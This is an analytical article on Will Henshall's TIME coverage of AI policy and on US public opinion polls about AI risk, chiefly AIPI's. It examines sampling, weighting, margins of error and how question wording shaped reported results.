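# Will Henshall's TIME reporting and public opinion polls about AI risk

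## What did Will Henshall write about public opinion on AI?

Will Henshall covered artificial intelligence for the American magazine TIME from June 2023 to mid-2024, when governments were drafting their first broad rules for AI and pollsters were asking Americans about the technology. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US nonprofit that Daniel Colson founded in 2023, commissions such polls and argues for more cautious development. The polling company YouGov runs surveys for clients and also publishes its own. Both published polls in which Americans wanted AI regulated and slowed.

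Four of Henshall's main stories on the direction of AI and AI policy cite no polls of the public. His policy reporting drew on experts, officials and people in the industry. In July 2024, when Henshall had been on TIME's AI beat for a year, his colleague Billy Perrigo wrote the magazine's exclusive on an AIPI poll in which most voters doubted that the US should race China without regulation.

### Career and funding

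Henshall studied chemistry at Oxford, then worked as an associate consultant at the consultancy Bain & Company and as a policy fellow at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. A biography from the British think tank SMF describes him as a master's student in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School who had researched regulation, the geopolitics of technical standards and online harms. TIME made him an editorial fellow covering technology, with a focus on AI. In July 2024 he joined the AI governance and policy staff of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to its *Will Henshall* page.

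Neither TIME nor Open Philanthropy names the funder of Henshall's fellowship in its biography of him. It may have been the Tarbell Fellowship, which pays early-career journalists a stipend and places them in newsrooms to cover AI. Tarbell took on its first seven fellows in 2023, and its organisers wrote in their call for 2024 applications that three of the seven were at TIME, but did not name them. TIME does credit Tarbell's support on its *Tharin Pillay* page, a biography of another editorial fellow. The dates would fit Henshall, but they don't establish that Tarbell funded him.

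### The stories under Henshall's byline

TIME's author listings for Will Henshall show 51 stories: 11 from 23 June to 21 September 2023, 20 more up to 15 December, and 20 from 5 February to 2 May 2024. None of the headlines is about a poll. Those about opinions of AI concern the views of prominent people or professionals: Bill Gates on the risks, Elon Musk on the end of jobs, the economist Anton Korinek on disruption, and investors at a summit in Dubai. Perhaps the closest to a survey of ordinary people is a March 2024 piece in which five people describe how they tip.

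The later record is much the same. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists four Henshall stories from the first week of June 2024: one on the rising cost of building AI, a profile of the forecaster Jaime Sevilla, a report with Perrigo on AI whistleblowers, and a piece on Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary. An unofficial copy of TIME's *Will Henshall* page also lists interviews with the heads of the French AI company Mistral and the chipmaker Intel, among others, but no poll story. The two survey stories from 2024 on TIME's AI page are by other reporters: Perrigo's AIPI exclusive of 8 July and Harry Booth's October story on a survey of teenagers by YouGov and the Center for Youth and AI.

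Henshall cites no poll of the public in the full text of four stories, which cover President Biden's executive order on AI, a policy paper by 24 AI experts, a Senate forum on AI, and the outlook for 2024. The headlines and summaries of four other stories mention no poll figures, but the full articles could include some. Those stories cover the House of Representatives' AI task force, who controls access to AI, AI fakes in elections, and the policy milestones of 2023.

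### What stood in for public opinion

In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, Henshall (2023) reported policy specialists' views on the order rather than whether voters backed it. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests, and Henshall asked the specialists what would happen if a model failed. Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, said this was "totally unclear". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to block the model or even order its deletion. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought such a step might bring a legal challenge.

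The political support discussed in the story is support among officials. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, another think tank, thought the order had a better chance than most of being carried out because the offices of the president, the vice president and the chief of staff backed it. He said President Trump's 2019 AI order lacked such backing and only one department carried it out. Kaushik's comments are useful evidence about whether agencies will carry out the order, but not about whether voters wanted it.

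TIME's *What to Expect From AI in 2024*, published under Henshall's byline on 11 January 2024, covers the public a little more. It presents five experts' predictions on subjects from electricity demand to the digital divide. It addresses public feeling mainly by reporting a prediction that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had made on a podcast that people would react to future AI models much as they do to new iPhones. Altman sells these models, and his prediction concerns customers' excitement rather than their fears. Henshall also reports that ChatGPT had more than 180 million users, but this figure doesn't measure public confidence in AI, since people can use a product every day and still want the government to restrain its maker.

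Of the four stories, Henshall's TIME report of 24 October 2023 comes closest to citing a poll. It covers a paper signed by 24 experts, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safe and ethical use, and wanted companies to obtain a licence before developing exceptionally capable models. Henshall notes in a parenthesis that these recommendations closely match the most popular policies in a May survey of experts. The remark supports his point that the paper restated an existing consensus among policy researchers who worry about extreme risks. He doesn't give the survey's percentages, sample size or sponsor.

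That survey and a public poll describe different populations. An expert survey's results apply to the people its organizers count as experts. They can be good evidence of which safeguards specialists think are workable, but they don't show whether the public has heard of licensing for AI models or would support it. Similarly, a poll in which most voters fear AI is evidence of what voters think, but weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. Henshall's story presents the public as an audience for the paper, which Bengio hoped would help policymakers, the media and the general public understand the risks.

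The same story includes two signature counts. Tens of thousands of people had signed a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, and more than 500 academics and industry leaders had signed a statement in May that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signature counts are an unreliable measure of concern because nobody records how many people read the text and declined to sign, and because the number depends heavily on the text. Pieter Abbeel, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed the October paper but not the earlier letters, and explained that its cautiously optimistic tone suited his view better.

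A day later Henshall reported for TIME on the second AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held with 21 invited guests. Schumer asked for a show of hands on whether AI innovation would need significant federal funding. Everyone raised a hand, according to Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who attended. At the first forum, which the heads of most of the large technology companies attended, Schumer had asked whether some sort of legislation would be necessary, and everyone agreed.

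It is easy to read too much into this unanimous show of hands. Schumer's office chose the guests, so their answers don't show what anyone else thought. They also answered in front of Schumer and one another. Guests could support "some sort of legislation" whether they wanted a strict licensing regime or the "light touch" bill, also in Henshall's story, under which companies would certify their own systems as safe. The vote also didn't reflect a dispute between guests. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, said that he had tried to raise the race towards superintelligence and that another guest had shut him down.

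Henshall also reports that Schumer and two Republican senators, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, named issues with bipartisan support, including the need to outcompete China. "Bipartisan" here refers to members of Congress, not voters. Voters in the poll that Perrigo reported nine months later were sceptical of the case for an unregulated race.

Henshall's story of 30 April 2024 on AI lobbying in Washington reported that technology giants were leading a surge in spending. He relied on interviews and on data from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in US politics. Lobbying records give the most weight to organisations with the largest budgets and leave out people who hold a view but hire no lobbyists, while interviews add the views of whoever the reporter chose to call. These are the right sources for a story about influence, but estimating what the public wants requires a method that gives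 people outside Washington a known chance of being surveyed, or at least reasonably approximates this.

### How an opinion poll works

A pollster chooses a population, such as all US adults, registered voters or likely voters, and questions a small part of it, called the sample. Ideally, the sample is chosen entirely at random, so that everyone in the population has a known probability of selection. Few people now answer calls from strangers, so many pollsters instead draw samples from opt-in online panels, made up of people who have signed up to take surveys, often for a small reward. Chance plays a part in who is drawn from a panel, but the panel's members selected themselves.

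Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the responses. If 600 of 1,000 respondents are women, but women make up 51 per cent of the population, the pollster counts each woman as 0.85 of a person and each man as 1.225 to match the population. If 70 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men favour a law, weighting lowers overall support from 62 per cent to about 60 per cent. Real polls adjust for several traits at once. Fox News, for instance, generally weights its polls of registered voters by age, race, education and area, using targets from sources that include census surveys and voter files. But weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster measures. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education, weighting won't remove that difference, which could affect the results of polls about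 AI.

Pollsters usually publish results in two documents. The toplines give the exact wording of each question and the overall percentages. The crosstabs break the answers down by party, age, sex and other groups. News stories seldom have room for a question's full wording, so the toplines are the place to check a headline.

Many questions about AI policy are forced choices, in which respondents read two or more positions and pick the one closest to their own. One position might be that companies should slow down, and the other that they should press ahead. This format produces clear percentages, but it also leads people who had never thought about the issue to pick an answer, and readers can't tell those answers from settled convictions in the topline results.

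The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the truth because the pollster questioned a sample and not everybody. For a simple random sample, at the customary 95 per cent level of confidence, the formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters usually quote it for that case. With 1,000 respondents it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points. A result of 50 per cent then means that the true figure probably lies between 47 and 53. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Subgroups fare worse: for 300 Republicans within the same poll the margin is about 5.7 points, and small differences between parties in the crosstabs may be nothing but chance.

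Published margins of error are often wider than the formula gives. The Star-Telegram reported that a later AIPI poll of 1,007 likely voters had a stated margin of 4.2 points, while the formula gives 3.1. The difference is probably due to weighting, which counts some respondents more than others and makes the results less precise than the sample size suggests. A simple random sample of about 540 people would have the same 4.2-point margin. For an opt-in panel, even the wider margin is approximate, because the formula assumes a random sample of the whole population.

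The margin of error also doesn't cover effects from the questions themselves. Fox News warns in the notes to its own AI poll that a question's wording and its place in the questionnaire can shift the results. A larger sample doesn't correct for either.

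## What did the AI Policy Institute's polls find, and how did TIME report them?

AIPI introduced itself in August 2023 with a poll of 1,001 American voters, which YouGov had conducted online from 18 to 21 July. In the poll, 62 per cent said they were concerned about AI, 21 per cent were excited and 16 per cent were neutral. AIPI published several more polls over the following year, and Perrigo's story in TIME was about one from June 2024.

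### The first poll, July 2023

AIPI commissioned this poll from YouGov. In such polls, the polling company finds the respondents, asks the questions and weights the answers. The client pays, usually has a large say in the questions, and decides which results to announce. YouGov weighted this sample by gender, age, race, education, region and 2020 presidential vote, according to *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023), a chart of the results by the market research firm EMARKETER. YouGov's experience is a good reason to trust the sample, but a weaker reason to accept AIPI's summary of the answers.

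That summary is in the AI Policy Institute's press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list by the research group AI Impacts, updated to January 2024, gives the poll's results more fully, question by question.

Eighty-two per cent of voters agreed that "tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", and 13 per cent disagreed. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that 56 per cent supported a federal agency to regulate AI, 14 per cent opposed one and 30 per cent were unsure.

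AIPI also announced that 86 per cent of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. In AI Impacts' breakdown, 28 per cent thought this extremely likely, 25 per cent very likely, 33 per cent somewhat likely and 7 per cent not at all likely. The 86 per cent is the sum of the first three groups, and only 53 per cent chose "extremely" or "very" likely. The list has no option between "somewhat" and "not at all", so voters who thought a catastrophe possible but improbable may well have picked "somewhat".

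AIPI wrote that 76 per cent of voters, including 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans, "believe" AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. But according to AI Impacts, the answers measured how concerned voters were, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think will probably never happen. 24 per cent were extremely concerned, 19 per cent very, 33 per cent somewhat and 18 per cent not at all. The share who were at least very concerned was therefore 43 per cent, which is still a lot for a danger that had become front-page news only that spring.

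Sixty-two per cent of respondents agreed that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly, while 26 per cent disagreed. Support was lower for the more concrete proposal of a legally enforced pause on advanced research, with 49 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

The AI Policy Institute published the results of its policy questions in a second release two days later. It reported that 64 per cent supported a package of licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced models, while 13 per cent opposed it. Respondents had read brief arguments before they answered. The most popular proposal, with 76 per cent support, was to require AI-generated images to carry proof of their origin. Of seven possible risks, the most widespread concern was that someone would use AI to hack voters' personal data, which worried 81 per cent.

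### Polls on the executive order and on candidates

After President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, AIPI surveyed 1,132 registered voters about it. This time it ran the survey itself, using Lucid, a marketplace for online survey respondents, and weighted the results to match its projection of the 2024 electorate. AIPI's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* reports that 69 per cent supported the order and 15 per cent opposed it. Among Republicans, 64 per cent supported it, which is high for an act of a Democratic president.

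The order is long and technical, so few voters can have read it, and many were probably reacting to the questionnaire's description of it. A broader question in the same poll depended less on such a description. Three-quarters of voters thought the government should do more to regulate AI, 18 per cent thought it had done enough, and 6 per cent thought it had done too much.

On 15 January 2024 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,021 voters about the coming elections. *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI* reports that 76 per cent preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because the risks are so large, and 24 per cent preferred one who favours a hands-off policy because the economic benefits are so significant. The question included a reason for each candidate's position, so voters were responding to the reasons as well as the policies. It included nothing else about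 the candidates, such as their party or their views on taxes and abortion, so the result shows which position voters prefer but is little evidence of whether AI would change their vote.

The two shares add up to 100, as do most of the others in that release, so AIPI either offered no "don't know" option or left those answers out. That makes the result hard to compare with July 2023, when 57 per cent of voters preferred government regulation, 18 per cent preferred self-regulation by the industry, and a quarter were undecided. In January, 65 per cent preferred government regulation and 35 per cent self-regulation. The 65 per cent is higher than the 57 per cent of all voters in July, but lower than the 76 per cent among those who took a side, so the two polls don't show which way opinion moved, if it moved at all.

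One January question, about whether voters trusted Biden or Donald Trump more on AI, did let them say they were not sure. Thirty-six per cent gave that answer, while 32 per cent named Biden and 29 per cent Trump.

### What the margins of error imply

The simple formula gives a margin of about 3.1 points for the January poll, while AIPI stated 5.1. The table compares the two margins for six AIPI polls and gives the size of the simple random sample that would have had the stated margin. The row for 3 May comes from AIPI's *AIPI Survey*, a toplines document evidently from 2024, and the row for early June comes from AIPI's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*.

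| Poll | Respondents | Margin by formula (points) | Stated margin (points) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 | 3.1 | 3.3 | about 880 |
| Executive order, 2023 | 1,132 | 2.9 | 3.8 | about 670 |
| 15 January 2024 | 1,021 | 3.1 | 5.1 | about 370 |
| 3 May 2024 | 1,053 | 3.0 | 4.9 | about 400 |
| 1–5 June 2024 | 1,481 | 2.5 | 5.0 | about 380 |
| Late June 2024 | 1,040 | 3.0 | 3.4 | about 830 |

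Pollsters express the widening caused by weighting as a number called the design effect, and the formula becomes

margin of error = 1.96 × √(design effect × p(1 − p) / n)

With equal weights the design effect is 1. For the January poll it would have to be (5.1 / 3.07)², or about 2.8, which would happen if, for example, a quarter of the respondents each counted 14 times as much as each of the others. For comparison, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reported a design effect of 1.67 for an AI survey of 1,320 adults, which widened its margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5.

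So the people who answered AIPI's January poll probably differed quite a lot from the electorate, and AIPI had to give some of them much more weight to correct for it. Its May toplines suggest another cause. Besides education, gender, race and the 2020 vote, AIPI weighted respondents by "survey engagement", which presumably means that people who appeared to answer carelessly counted for less. That is a sensible precaution with online panels, but it also makes the result depend on fewer answers.

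This matters for subgroups and for close results, such as the three-point gap between Biden and Trump, but it doesn't cast doubt on a finding of 76 against 24. If Republicans made up a third of the January sample and the weighting affected them as it did everyone else, the margin of error on their answers was almost 9 points.

The late June poll, the one in TIME, has an unusually narrow stated margin of error, much narrower than that of the larger poll AIPI had finished a few weeks earlier. Either this sample needed far less correction or AIPI calculated the margin differently.

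### TIME's exclusive of July 2024

Perrigo's story ran under the headline TIME's *U.S. Voters Value Safe AI Development Over Racing Against China, Poll Shows*, with a subheading to the effect that voters "don't buy the argument" for racing ahead. Its opening sentence has a large majority of voters sceptical that the US should race to build ever more powerful AI, without domestic regulation, in order to compete with China. Three results support this:

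- 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible.
- 50 per cent of voters wanted the US to use its lead to stop every country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and tough testing rules. Another 23 per cent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China.
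- 63 per cent thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 per cent disagreed.

In TIME, Perrigo reports that AIPI carried out the poll and describes the institute as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, so readers could see that the results agreed with the institute's position. Perrigo also gives the sample size, the margin of error and the traits on which the sample was representative.

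The story quotes only Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, who interprets the results and also comments on a Supreme Court ruling about the powers of federal agencies. Perrigo summarises the industry's argument about China and gives the case for and against open-source AI in a sentence each. But he doesn't quote anyone from an AI company, an advocate of faster development or an independent polling specialist, any of whom might have objected to how the questions were worded.

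Colson told TIME that voters want a third way between stopping AI and giving the industry free rein, and that people "overwhelmingly want" this option when AIPI presents it. This fits the 75 per cent result well enough, but somewhat overstates support in the question that mentions China, where half the voters chose the middle path and 27 per cent chose neither option.

### The choice behind the 75 per cent

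TIME quotes one option as "taking a careful controlled approach", which meant blocking the release of any tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use to harm the US. The other was "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with "extremely powerful AI".

The first option combines a general attitude, a specific policy and a frightening reason for both. A voter could choose it just to keep dangerous tools from terrorists, which almost everyone wants. The second option includes no comparable threat. It presents being first as a benefit to the US, but leaves out the main reason advocates give for racing, which is what might happen if China got there first. Voters may even have taken the phrase "extremely powerful AI" as a warning.

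The options are also compatible. A company could develop AI as fast as possible and still refuse to release anything terrorists might use. Many people who want the US to beat China would favour this, since Chinese laboratories can use published models too. Those people had to choose between two things they wanted, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would accept slower development.

The question was still informative. Voters put keeping dangerous tools away from enemies well ahead of speed, in equal proportions across both parties. Only a minority favored being first, which weakens the claim that the public is impatient for more powerful AI.

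The industry argues that regulation would slow American companies and let China take the lead. The result can't show that voters reject this argument, because neither option, as TIME quotes them, contains it. To test that, a pollster would have to tell people about this risk and ask whether they would still want the rules. The 50 to 23 question comes closer because it mentions China, but its more popular option has the US using its "advantage in the AI race", so voters who chose it were not agreeing to give up the lead.

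Support for an export ban fits this reading. More Republicans (73 per cent) than Democrats (59 per cent) backed the ban, and denying powerful models to China is a way of competing with it. The export question was probably fairer as well. The AI Policy Institute's May survey presented both sides' arguments. Supporters said that China relies on US technology and that terrorists could use American models in attacks, while detractors said that controls would harm innovation, burden small companies and be hard to enforce. In that survey, 64 per cent supported a ban, 13 per cent opposed it and 23 per cent were undecided, almost the same as in June. AIPI's January 2025 export question began with the same words as the May one, so AIPI probably used this version in June 2024 too.

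The May toplines also show how much the answer options affect the results. Asked whether AI progress should be going faster or slower, with no option to say the pace was about right, 83 per cent of respondents said slower and 17 per cent faster. In the same survey, only 50 per cent agreed that it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly, and 33 per cent disagreed.

### Is the figure 82 per cent or 72?

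Perrigo's story ends with earlier AIPI results, including that 82 per cent of Americans prefer slowing down AI development and 8 per cent would like to speed it up. AIPI's August 2023 launch release reported 72 per cent for slowing down and the same 8 per cent for speeding up.

Both versions circulated from the start. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*, published the week of the launch, gives 82% against 8%, while The Hill reported 72%. The AI Policy Institute's home page also shows 82% against 8%.

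AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) describes two questions YouGov asked about the pace of AI. On the first, after reading brief arguments, 82 per cent of respondents chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8 per cent chose "We should speed up development". On the second, 72 per cent wanted to slow down the development and deployment of AI and 12 per cent wanted it to go more quickly.

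TIME's pair of numbers is therefore correct. AIPI's release gives the wrong pair, apparently because it combines the 72 per cent from one question with the 8 per cent from the other. But TIME describes the 82 per cent loosely. Going "slowly and deliberately" can simply mean taking care, and some people who think the present pace is fine might choose it over speeding up. The better figure for the share of voters who wanted AI development to slow down is 72 per cent, with 12 per cent on the other side.

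A second number in the same paragraph is probably wrong. TIME reported that 83 per cent of Americans believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. AIPI's home page also gives 83 per cent, but its launch release gives 83 per cent in the opening and 86 per cent in the list of findings. The three answers that make up the total add up to 86, and rounding could change that sum by only about a point. The error slightly understates how worried the public was in the poll.

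### Axios and Public Citizen

Before AIPI offered TIME a poll in advance, it had made the same arrangement with Axios, whose *Exclusive poll* presented the July 2023 results. Under such an arrangement, the outlet gets a story that its competitors don't have, and the sponsor gets prominent coverage. Like TIME, Axios quoted only Colson and told readers that AIPI favours a cautious approach. It repeated the press release's mistaken pairing of 72 and 8, and it gave the dates and number of respondents but no margin of error.

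Axios gave better context. It warned that support for regulation doesn't mean that voters trust politicians to get the rules right, and cited a study by the accounting firm KPMG that put US confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI at 49 per cent. It also cited the communications firm Edelman's finding that Americans still held net positive views of technology. Perrigo's story mentions polling by "the AIPI and others", but every figure in it is AIPI's. A result from another source on China or on trust in government would have given readers something to compare with the 75 per cent.

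*Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, an April 2026 memo from the US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, still uses the TIME story as evidence. It links to the story under a heading that Americans "overwhelmingly reject" the idea that competition with China justifies leaving AI unregulated. The memo repeats Perrigo's opening sentence almost word for word, but changes his "large majority" to "three out of four American voters". TIME told its readers that AIPI campaigns for caution, but the memo credits the poll to AIPI without mentioning this. It does quote both poll options, including the mention of terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a careful reader can see that neither option mentions leaving AI unregulated.

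## How much do the answers depend on the wording of the question?

Changing the wording of a question about AI can change the result by tens of percentage points, but it seldom changes which side is larger. In AIPI's July 2023 poll, 82 per cent of voters took the cautious side on one question about pace and 72 per cent on another. Results differ more between pollsters, most of all on catastrophe. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave an answer that a headline could present as fear of extinction from AI ranged from 4 per cent in one poll to 76 per cent in AIPI's.

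### The pace of AI development

Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) describes the polling company's survey of US adults from 18 to 24 January 2024. Respondents read that some people want to speed up AI because it will bring technology that "makes our lives better and our economies richer", while others want to slow it down because it "poses safety risks and could disrupt workers' livelihoods". They then placed themselves on a seven-point scale between the two positions. Adding up the three points on each side gives 47 per cent for slowing down and 24 per cent for speeding up, with 29 per cent at the midpoint.

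Verasight's summary gives a sample size of 3,000, but its data table and recommended citation give 1,000. The smaller number is almost certainly right, because the stated margin of error is 3.5 points. The simple formula gives 3.1 points for 1,000 people and 1.8 for 3,000, so a sample of 3,000 would need a very high design effect, about 3.8, to have a margin that wide.

The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes towards artificial minds, asked about the pace of AI in a 2023 supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The question gave no arguments, and people could call the pace too fast, fine or too slow, or say they were not sure. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens from 9 to 11 May 2026: "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" Three weeks later, the Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 citizens asked a slightly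 different question, whether AI was "advancing too quickly or too slowly", and offered a "don't know" option.

| Poll | Too fast, or slow down (%) | About right, or midpoint (%) | Too slow, or speed up (%) | Don't know (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49 | 30 | 2.5 | 19 |
| Verasight, January 2024 | 47 | 29 | 24 | no such option |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71 | 27 | 2 | no such option |
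| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 |

The similarity between the AIMS and Verasight results in the first column is partly a coincidence. The third column shows the effect of wording more clearly. Hardly anyone says AI progress is too slow, yet a quarter of Verasight's respondents leaned towards speeding it up after reading a reason to do so. Someone can be content with the present pace and still be drawn to better lives and richer economies. So the fact that very few people call AI progress "too slow" is poor evidence that the case for faster progress appeals to no one.

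AIPI's May 2024 poll offered no middle option, and 83 per cent said slower and 17 per cent faster. The lack of a middle option explains much, but not all, of the gap between this poll and Verasight's. Even if everyone who chose the midpoint in Verasight's poll had chosen slower, the total for slower would have reached only 76 per cent. The rest of the gap must come from the arguments Verasight supplied, differences between the samples, chance, or a change of opinion in the four months between the polls.

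Comparing 2023 with 2026 raises the same difficulty. The share answering "too fast" rose by 22 points between the AIMS survey and the Economist/YouGov poll of early May 2026, but only the AIMS respondents could say they were not sure. Excluding the undecided, the share was 60 per cent in the AIMS survey and 71 and 74 per cent in the two 2026 polls, so roughly half of the rise disappears. Most of the remaining 11 to 14 points is probably a real change of opinion, but different organisations ran the surveys on different samples, and the results can't separate the effect of those differences from change over time. The arguments, the scale and the date all changed between Verasight's poll and the 2026 ones, so that comparison provides almost no evidence of a trend.

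The two 2026 polls are a cleaner test of wording because the same company ran both within a month. The share answering "too fast" fell by six points, slightly more than chance alone would usually produce. The most likely cause is the new "don't know" option. YouGov (2026) reported the two results side by side and called the questions similar, which is fair as long as readers don't take the drop as evidence that opinions changed.

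Some questions about pace measure surprise rather than preference, and people can welcome a pace that surprises them. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51 per cent of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38 per cent about as fast and 8 per cent less fast.

The AIMS survey also shows how far people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, which researchers call acquiescence. Seventy-one per cent supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37 per cent opposed it when asked whether they did. These figures add up to 108 per cent, so some of the support came from asking about support rather than opposition.

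### Testing the wording of a pause

Comparisons between separate polls always mix the effect of wording with other differences. A pollster can avoid this by randomly assigning different versions of a question to people in one sample. YouGov did this from 7 to 11 April 2023, when it asked 1,000 adult citizens about the proposal in that spring's open letter to pause some AI development for six months.

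One group was asked only whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause, and 57 per cent supported it while 22 per cent opposed it. A second group first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause in a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity". In that group, 61 per cent supported the pause and 19 per cent opposed it. A third group read about the letter and about critics who thought it overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits", and 60 per cent supported the pause while 20 per cent opposed it.

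YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tried. But with about 330 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is 7 or 8 points. YouGov would have noticed a 20-point effect but could easily have missed one of 5 points.

The result changed more between two polls with the same wording. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults the version that mentioned the technology leaders, and 69 per cent supported a pause while 13 per cent opposed it. The letter was fresh news at the time. In the second poll, the question followed several others about what might end the human race, though those would probably raise support for a pause rather than lower it. Chance in the smaller second sample may explain part of the eight-point drop.

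Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a more neutral version to 2,444 US adults later in April. Respondents were told that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without being given the number, and that other technology leaders disagreed. Even with this wording, an estimated 51 per cent of the population supported a pause, about twice the 25 per cent who opposed it, while 20 per cent were neutral and 4 per cent didn't know. Rethink Priorities thought that its neutral framing might explain the lower support. That is plausible, but it also recruited respondents from a different source, the online research pool Prolific, and used a statistical model to turn their answers into national estimates.

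### Three ways to ask about catastrophe

Pollsters can ask whether AI might cause a disaster, or whether people are concerned that it might. They can ask how likely the disaster is. Or they can list several threats and ask which is most likely. The table gives 2023 results on human extinction for all three formats.

| What respondents said about AI | Poll | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned that it will end the human race | YouGov, April | 46 |
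| At least somewhat likely to end the human race, with no time limit | YouGov, April | 44 |
| At least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April | 22 |
| At least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April | 9 |
| Among the (up to three) likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov | about 17 |
| The single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April | 4 |

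Concern is the hardest of these to interpret. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, a person who says they are "somewhat concerned" may be describing how probable extinction is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel. YouGov's April poll, which found 46 per cent concerned about AI, also found 66 per cent at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 25 per cent about an alien invasion. Given the result for aliens, some of the concern about AI is probably a polite response to being asked.

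The same poll contains stronger evidence that wording affects answers. Before naming any threat, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. More people were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons, even though that is only one of the possible causes. Psychologists call this kind of error the conjunction fallacy. Naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine, and more people then express concern about it.

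YouGov found the same share of people concerned about AI causing human extinction, 46 per cent, in two polls that asked about it differently. In the earlier April poll, the question about extinction followed one that mentioned "profound risks" from AI, and critics online said this could have influenced the answers. In the second poll, YouGov moved the question later, added eight other threats, and let people say that AI couldn't possibly end humanity, which 10 per cent did.

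Answers to questions about likelihood depend heavily on the time limit. Rethink Priorities' respondents were more than twice as likely to expect extinction within 50 years as within 10. YouGov's question had no deadline, so people could count a danger centuries away. The answer scales also differed. Someone who thinks the risk is small but real would naturally choose "slightly likely" in the Rethink Priorities survey, which counted only answers of "moderately likely" or above. The same person might have told YouGov that extinction was "somewhat likely".

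Results differ again when pollsters ask for a number. Rethink Priorities (2024) reported that in its earlier work the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 per cent, while the median was about 15 per cent. So about half of the respondents gave a chance of 15 per cent or more. That is an enormous risk by the standards of other technologies, but many of these respondents would presumably not call extinction "likely".

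People might also hide their views for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. To check this, Rethink Priorities asked its April respondents what share of the population they thought would rate extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 per cent and the average was 18 per cent, while 9 per cent gave it that rating themselves. This may mean that a few people understated their own fears, or just that they overestimated other people's.

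Polls that ask people to choose one threat from a list produce low figures for AI because people who worry about AI may worry more about something else. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 42 per cent chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction, and climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic also came ahead of AI. Someone who puts the risk from nuclear war at 20 per cent and the risk from AI at 15 per cent would choose nuclear war, and their concern about AI would not appear in the results. The 4 per cent who chose AI therefore show that it ranked low, but more people may have taken the danger seriously.

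Two YouGov polls from the summer of 2025 show the same gap between formats. In June, YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 citizens directly about AI ending the human race, and 43 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. In August, YouGov let 1,128 citizens choose up to three threats from a list, and 16 per cent chose "robots / artificial intelligence", while 55 per cent chose nuclear war. Both samples came from YouGov's panel, less than two months apart, so the format must account for nearly all of the 27-point difference.

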